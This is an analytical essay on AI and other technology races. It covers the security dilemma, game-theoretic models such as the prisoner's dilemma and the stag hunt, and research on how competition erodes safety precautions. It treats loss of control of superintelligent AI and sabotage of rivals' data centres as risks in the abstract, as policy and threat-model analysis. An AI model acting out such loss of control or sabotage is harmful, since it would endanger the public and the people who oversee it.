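# Does escalatory competition produce safer outcomes in technology races?

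## What is escalatory competition, and what would count as a safer outcome?

A technology race is a contest in which several parties develop the same technology and each gains by being first or ahead. In escalatory competition, a state or company responds to a rival's progress by speeding up, cutting the rival off from what it needs, or threatening or using force. The alternative is restraint, either unilateral or by agreement. Britain and Germany faced this choice over battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union faced it over nuclear weapons. The United States and China, along with their leading companies, now face it over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

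The American debate about the hydrogen bomb is a simple example of the dispute. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, officials in Washington had to decide whether to rush to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb before the Soviets did. According to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was so wide that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. Both sides wanted the United States to be safe, and much of their disagreement was about how dangerous losing the race would be.

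### Four ways to answer a rival

A government in that position has roughly four options. Acceleration means speeding up its own work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended this for AI, proposing a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. Denial means cutting off a rival's inputs. Successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to do this, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND. Coercion means threatening or using force or sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a rival's data centres. A proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would base deterrence on such threats. The fourth option is an agreement to slow, limit or ban the technology, which many people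 in the AI industry called for in 2026.

Governments often combine these, not always consistently. The US government has talked of winning an AI race while repeatedly loosening its controls on the chips China can buy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the possible gap to the one between people and frogs or field mice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over AI research, since each generation would help build a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. A country that went through it first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist its demands.

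Some analysts doubt that such a lead is possible. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a single strike. The attacker could never test the plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead before its holder could use it.

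### Three harms, and the trades between them

"Safer" here means a lower chance of war, of a catastrophic accident or loss of control, and of lasting domination by a hostile rival. These three harms follow the "triple risk" that Rendall and colleagues see in a race to superintelligence. Being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war are familiar dangers from earlier arms races, but loss of control, in their account, is new.

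They argue that war becomes likelier because automation shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. Loss of control becomes likelier, in their account, because AGI is quicker to build without regard for safety. A race also leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and it makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. The loser fears domination, but their paper points out a danger that the definition omits, which is that a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the winning country.

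A policy that reduces the risk of one of these harms can easily increase the risk of another. Whether acceleration does this is disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it for safety work at the critical moment. If he is right, acceleration lowers both the risk of domination and the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China does not attack while it falls behind and the leader actually uses its lead for safety, which they doubt the current American administration would do.

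Denial has a different weakness, because a state that loses access to something vital may try to seize the source. Jervis counts the need for secure wartime supplies among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, already a source of high tension between Washington and Beijing. Coercion might stop a reckless programme, and with it the dangers of accident and domination, but it directly risks war. Restraint eases the pressure to cut corners, but if only one side holds back, the developer that cares least about safety may develop the technology first.

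Some people disagree about speed because they fear different harms. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, regards the pace itself as the danger, since rivals under pressure skimp on safety and security. Kreps is thinking mainly of war between states, while Brundage also worries about accidents and misuse, which haste makes more likely even if every government knows how its capabilities compare with its rivals'.

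The three harms also have no common scale, so two people could agree on how likely each one is and still want opposite policies. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

### When strength deters and when it provokes

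The security dilemma underlies much of this competition. Steps that one state takes to protect itself often make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if nobody wants a fight. Jervis illustrates this with the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. The same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. The British saw only that a stronger German navy would expose their islands to invasion.

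In a 1976 book, Jervis described two rival accounts of how such contests go wrong. A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), compares them. In the deterrence model, a state invites attack by showing weakness. It makes concessions in the hope of better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and asks for more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it. In the spiral model, a state's show of strength provokes attack. The state punishes or threatens its rival in the hope of better behaviour, but the rival grows frightened or angry and hardens its position. The state then decides that its first threat was too mild.

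Suppose a state doubles its spending on a contested technology. In the deterrence model, the rival sees that it cannot win easily and lowers its demands. In the spiral model, the rival speeds up too and trusts the first state less, and both end up poorer and in more danger.

Experience does not easily settle the matter, because a government in a spiral tends to take the spiral as proof of the rival's bad intentions. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. A state that believes everyone knows its aims are peaceful will take any objection as an admission of bad intentions. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War, they treated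 Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy was well suited to a nervous but peaceful Germany, and in Jervis's judgement it "helped destroy Europe".

So the right answer depends heavily on what the rival wants. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, since it reads any concession as weakness, while conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely thinks it has been wronged. It also describes concessions as riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims have no legitimacy, or when the concession adds to its power and so lets it seek things it could not have taken before. Conceding an AI lead that helps the rival build its next lead would be an extreme example.

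A spiral can continue even when neither side misjudges the other. A companion handout from MIT OpenCourseWare separates conflicts driven by misperception from "tragic" ones that arise from security competition itself. Better knowledge of the rival might end a spiral of misperception, but it would not be enough to end a tragic one, because each side's fear is reasonable.

China's aims are therefore central to the AI debate. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. Aschenbrenner worried more about what an authoritarian government would do if it won.

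The other condition is that defensive measures look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state that only wants to keep what it has can show this by buying defences, and an aggressor gives warning by what it builds. A treaty can also ban offensive weapons and allow defensive ones. Fixed fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive measure, but even they don't prove that a state has no aggressive aims. Germany's western forts in the 1930s were meant to keep France out while German power grew in Central Europe. In Jervis's time, submarine-launched missiles were a better sign of defensive intent. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not hunt other submarines, so each side could add to its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, without threatening the other's. Land-based missiles could be used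 either to retaliate or to strike first, so a rival could learn very little about a state's aims from a build-up of them.

The dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. It is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike, because peaceful states then have to arm and act like aggressors. Europe's leaders believed they faced something close to this in 1914. The dilemma almost disappears when defence has the advantage and looks different from attack. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. It is still unclear whether AI favours the attacker.

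### Two games

Game theorists use two simple models to show the role of trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will still chase the rabbit.

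Abraham and colleagues show that a race to AGI can be either game. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and the winner gets a larger prize than the runner-up. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to win. Acceleration by either country lowers the payoff for both, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

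Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the winner's prize be 10 and the runner-up's 2, and let a country that holds back while the other races win a quarter of the time. With a shared cost of 1, the average payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
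| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets a payoff of 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Country 1 therefore races either way. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both get 5 when they could have had 6. A promise to hold back would not help, since each country would gain by breaking it.

Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone. The result is a stag hunt:

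| Shared cost of 3 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country whose rival holds back now gets 6 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the country gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both last, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two in three.

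The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the shared cost passes 2, which is what a country gains, before counting the danger, by racing against a rival that waits. This threshold rises with the gap between winning and losing. If that gap grew from 8 to more than 12, the players would still be in a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 3. A government may therefore see no point in trust if it thinks defeat means domination, but it has strong reason to seek trust if it fears the technology more than the rival. The model simplifies by assuming that both countries see the same risks and that one country racing does as much damage as both racing.

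Planners can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did, and it recommended building.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

Fear of a rival can lead to two kinds of first strike. A preemptive attack is meant to head off an assault the attacker thinks is imminent. The political scientist Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. A preventive attack comes earlier, against a rival that may have no plan to strike but looks likely to become more dangerous. Bombing a country's data centres because it might reach superintelligence in two years would be preventive.

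Preemption tempts states when striking first brings a large advantage, and it loses its appeal once both sides have forces that can survive a surprise attack. Prevention is harder to head off because the worry is about the future, and promises about the future may not hold. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to today's policy. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger.

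Rendall and colleagues find reasons to doubt that either superpower would go so far over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion might quickly change leaders' minds. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were technically impossible.

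## Why do competitors in a race accept more danger than they would choose alone?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the danger of racing is fixed. Real competitors choose how careful to be, and each has to consider that a rival could get ahead while it takes precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of this problem that much of the later work on AI races builds on.

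### The lead and the enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the chance that the AI works as intended equals that team's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, which harms everyone.

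A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since caution would cost it nothing. All the danger in the model comes from competition.

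Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them the lead. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. The second team can overtake only with a safety level below s − lead, so overtaking is worth at most s − lead to it. If it stands aside, the leader wins and the second team gets s × (1 − enmity). It therefore stands aside when

s − lead ≤ s × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to s × enmity ≤ lead. The leader wants the highest safety level that still keeps its rival out, which is

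safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, it could lose the race. At a safety level of 0.5, for example, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by standing aside. The leader accepts the 60% risk to prevent this, so the second team never overtakes in this example.

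Both sides of the policy debate can use this formula. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%, which supports acceleration by whoever is ahead. Raising enmity to 1 with the original lead cuts safety to 0.2, which is a reason to avoid threats and hostile talk. A crash programme might well increase both the lead and enmity, and if it doubled both, safety would stay at 0.4. If the team that is behind accelerates, safety falls at first because the lead shrinks.

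### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit. The higher the limit, the more the race depends on skill and the less on taking risks. When the limit is close to 0, skipping precautions is almost the only way to win, so the teams take none.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. With an enmity of 1 and an upper limit of 1.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

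| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

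Races in the model are always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', which surprised its authors. A team that knows it is level with a rival also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Whether teams know everyone's skill or only their own matters less, though knowing everyone's is safer when enmity is low and skill counts for little.

That finding assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a small advantage raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close sharply cut their precautions. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive,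 meaning that a small advantage almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous.

The Manhattan Project shows how a rival's imagined progress can affect decisions. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team's calculations showed that this was unlikely, but he and his colleagues worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly attribute the preference for speed to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

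A longer lead may not always reduce risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same team's work, a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This weakens the case for a big lead against a bitter rival, which is where hawks think it matters most.

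### The prize and the shared hazard

Those models describe the choice between speed and safety but don't specify how long a race might last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a timeline by modeling a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

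The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability and builds up over time. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%.

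Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means living longer with the models already in use. Competing labs have two reasons to hurry that they would not have if they acted as one. Each wants to win a commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. Gan calls this second effect the hazard externality.

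These effects can be measured by how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everyone, the required reduction is only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the rewards later. When three labs race, each requires a reduction of 8.3 points. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the hazard externality for 0.5.

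| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

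The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so it is hard to separate their contributions to the danger. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% of the original gap if the hazard externality has already been removed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is about 65%.

The first row of the table is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they would choose this share. The model estimates how much a common rule would change such a race, but it is not independent evidence that a race would be so dangerous.

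Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so even 0.06% of it is more than a lab's entire supply at the start. If investors bought fewer chips because progress had slowed, the common rule would take even longer to reach the end. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that the value of winning makes up half of what is at stake for the industry.

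The results vary with these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the contest explains only 44% of the gap on average. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, a common rule extends it to 84 months, again with a risk of about 4%. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, labs would not settle on spending half their computing power on capability at any strength of contest, and at the original strength they would race as fast as they could.

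The productivity of safety research matters even more. If time brought no new safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger from existing models, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if it produces useful safety work. More productive safety research also lowers the risk from racing, but labs respond by going faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of that reduction.

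A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. When one of the three labs adopts the very slow pace, the other two cut their capability share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan expects little effect on speed from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but sets no limit on pace. If labs instantly published all their findings, they would slow to the common-rule pace, because no lab could get ahead. Foreign rivals could read those findings too, a problem the model leaves out.

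### Going ahead at a loss

Labs in Gan's model race because they expect to gain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a worse case, in which competitors deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. They deploy it anyway because a disaster would hit them even if only their rival deployed the AI.

Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the first country to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it lowers a country's payoff by 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a disaster would lower each country's payoff by 200. Going first has an expected payoff of 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Each country would still rather go first, because coming second has an expected payoff of −100, with the same risk of disaster and no chance of the gain.

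If the cost of disaster doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, but going first is still better by 40. The increase doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both payoffs equally. Tan calls the conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it covers prizes worth between 20 and 220, and doubling the cost of disaster raises the upper limit to 420. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that refrains from striking can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

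The argument assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get 0, which is far better than −60, so a country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan leaves this possibility out, reasoning that the race has already begun and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The result shows how hard it is to stop once each country expects the other to deploy, but it does not show that this expectation is inevitable.

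Competitors have a stronger incentive to go first if they think their own precautions are better than their rivals'. If a government thinks that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, its loss from coming second is 120 instead of 100. This extra incentive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", grows with the harm a disaster would do, so those who most fear a catastrophe may race the hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

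Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy early. With the numbers above, the runner-up would need to receive about 48% of the prize to stop either country from deploying earlier than is best for both together. Making the winner liable for an unsafe deployment would also help, but full deterrence would require a deposit worth twice each country's loss from the disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe.

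Companies can fall into the same trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them, yet they still race. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

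Their model also complicates the case for denial. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work. In that case, limiting computing power could make AGI less safe. But this result applies to limits on a whole industry, whereas export controls on one foreign rival would also change who is ahead.

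### When the dilemma dissolves

The models so far mostly make restraint look hopeless. With a large enough shared cost, though, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the exact condition is

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c,

where A is the winner's prize, B is the runner-up's, c is the shared cost, and x is the chance that a country wins if it holds back while its rival races. A government could therefore escape the dilemma without fearing the technology any more than before, if it learned that speeding up would do little to improve its chance of winning.

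Abraham and colleagues also spread the race over many rounds, each with some chance of AGI. Until AGI arrives, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems close. If racing alone is worth 1 more than joint restraint once AGI arrives, and the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, restraint must earn about 0.11 more per round than racing alone to last. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 1 more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two rival firms have further ways to hold back when they watch and respond to each other over time.

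*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, gives a much weaker condition for cooperation. It compares building superintelligence with a full pause in which nobody builds it. A 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

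The two models reach different conclusions because restraint means something different in each. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will develop AGI in any case, so a country that holds back may still lose. In the essay, nobody loses if both sides pause. Fear of losing still matters there, because the more a country fears losing, the more it would regret pausing while its rival builds, and the more trust it needs before pausing. But an agreement that reliably stopped both programmes would reduce the temptation to race more than one that only slowed them.

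*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It argues that racing may bring smaller benefits than supporters assume and that it makes the rival more likely to race. The second point matters because a standard one-shot game holds the rival's choice fixed, while real governments react to what they see.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a model of the United States and China in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike to the model makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

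### Does the winner take most, and does safety cost speed?

Nearly all of these results assume that coming first is worth far more than coming second. When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe under racing falls from 75% to 49%, while making it twice as decisive raises the chance to 81%. Abraham and colleagues point out that the runner-up might do better than the winner by learning from the winner's work. Fearon doubts whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power, which also suggests a smaller prize, at least in war.

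Competitors act on what they expect to win, so a smaller prize would make the race safer only if they knew it was smaller. A false belief that the first country to reach AGI will rule the world could lead to the same cuts in safety as a true one.

The assumption that safety slows development has some support. Tan points to OpenAI, which disbanded the team responsible for the safety of future superintelligent systems in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. This fits the theory, though it does not show that competition was the cause. But Abraham and colleagues suggest that haste might also slow a developer down, by leading to minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress.

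Removing the direct trade-off might not end the problem. In one of Gan's tests, every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, and can take the difference from the share that serves customers. The labs then raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe choices moved a player forward one step, while unsafe choices moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%,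 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

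This pattern fits the idea that rivals push each other to take more risk, and it suggests that greater danger may do little to deter them. However, the experiment did not test the shared catastrophe at the centre of the models, because each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk.

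## When do rivals hold back without being made to?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce. They were describing a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites the exchange as a sign that the labs' problem is partly one of coordination.

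In many models of AI races, each competitor chooses only once. Real labs can watch each other and change speed, so each can make its restraint depend on what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists published in September 2026, examines when such conditional restraint is enough to slow a race without government intervention.

### Racing and pacing

In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold do both firms face the risk of a disaster, which would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

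The economists compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they slow down so that safety work can keep up. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other advance exactly as fast as the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is ahead, the other races to draw level, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it catch up.

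Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows a team to be careful.

### When pacing pays and when it lasts

Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that safety rises at half of full speed. A year of full-speed progress adds 20% to a firm's own profits and takes 10% off its rival's. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace. Firms discount future profits by 15% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the model's formulas give these values, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

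| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

Both firms are better off pacing when

hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the profit growth from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's. Here the right-hand side is 0.5 × (20% − 10%), or 5% a year. This is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing.

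That condition compares two joint outcomes, neither of which a firm can choose alone. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its own choice while the other keeps to its strategy. Suppose the hazard is 8% and the rival will race whatever happens. A firm level with the rival gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival will go above the threshold anyway. A firm slightly ahead could hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival caught up, but it would lose 10 percentage points of profit growth a year to avoid an 8% hazard, so it would race too.

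Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g) × α, which is 10% in this example. Between 5% and 10%, the firms could pace, but they could also be stuck in a race that both would like to end. More danger makes restraint easier in this model. Tan finds instead that a worse disaster leaves the choice unchanged, because Tan assumes the rival will go ahead regardless.

At a hazard of 3% a year, the firms race because racing is more profitable, even though the chance of disaster would reach one in two after about 23 years. A disaster would also harm people who get none of the profits. The model leaves out this wider harm, and according to the paper, firms would pace more readily if they took any of it into account.

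### The threat of a future race

A threat can keep both firms pacing when the hazard is between 5% and 10%. The threat, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is that both firms will race forever if either breaks away. With a hazard of 8%, a firm that breaks away gives up a future worth 10 for one worth 7.7. The threat is credible because once one firm is racing, the other does best to race too. Above 10%, a firm might not carry out the threat, but pacing can last without it.

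Threatening to race is the only way escalation leads to safety in the model, and it works only while neither firm carries out the threat. Both firms must also expect to be worse off if they race. At a hazard of 3%, both prefer racing, so the threat would deter neither. The firms in the basic model see each other's progress perfectly, so they never trigger the threat by mistake. Between real rivals, one false alarm could start a race that the strategy has no way to end.

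Rewards can also support restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides do better by keeping the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer.

Pacing also has to start early enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. With the numbers above and a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years, because racing would serve them better than a longer pause. The paper also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure it.

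Faster safety research would make rivals more likely to hold back. If safety rose at three quarters of full speed instead of half, pacing would sacrifice less growth, and the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. At a hazard of 8%, pacing would then be the only outcome left.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. They can also deploy a weaker version that is less likely to cause a disaster. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above 17%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too, and if its rival draws level, both use only the weaker version.

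An advance that cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% could make disaster more likely, because both states would start using that version. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research makes waiting more rewarding because it lets both firms advance without danger, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a partial safety advance can make rushing more attractive. Large advances are safer than small ones in the latter model, because once both states are using their most powerful versions, any further improvement lowers the risk.

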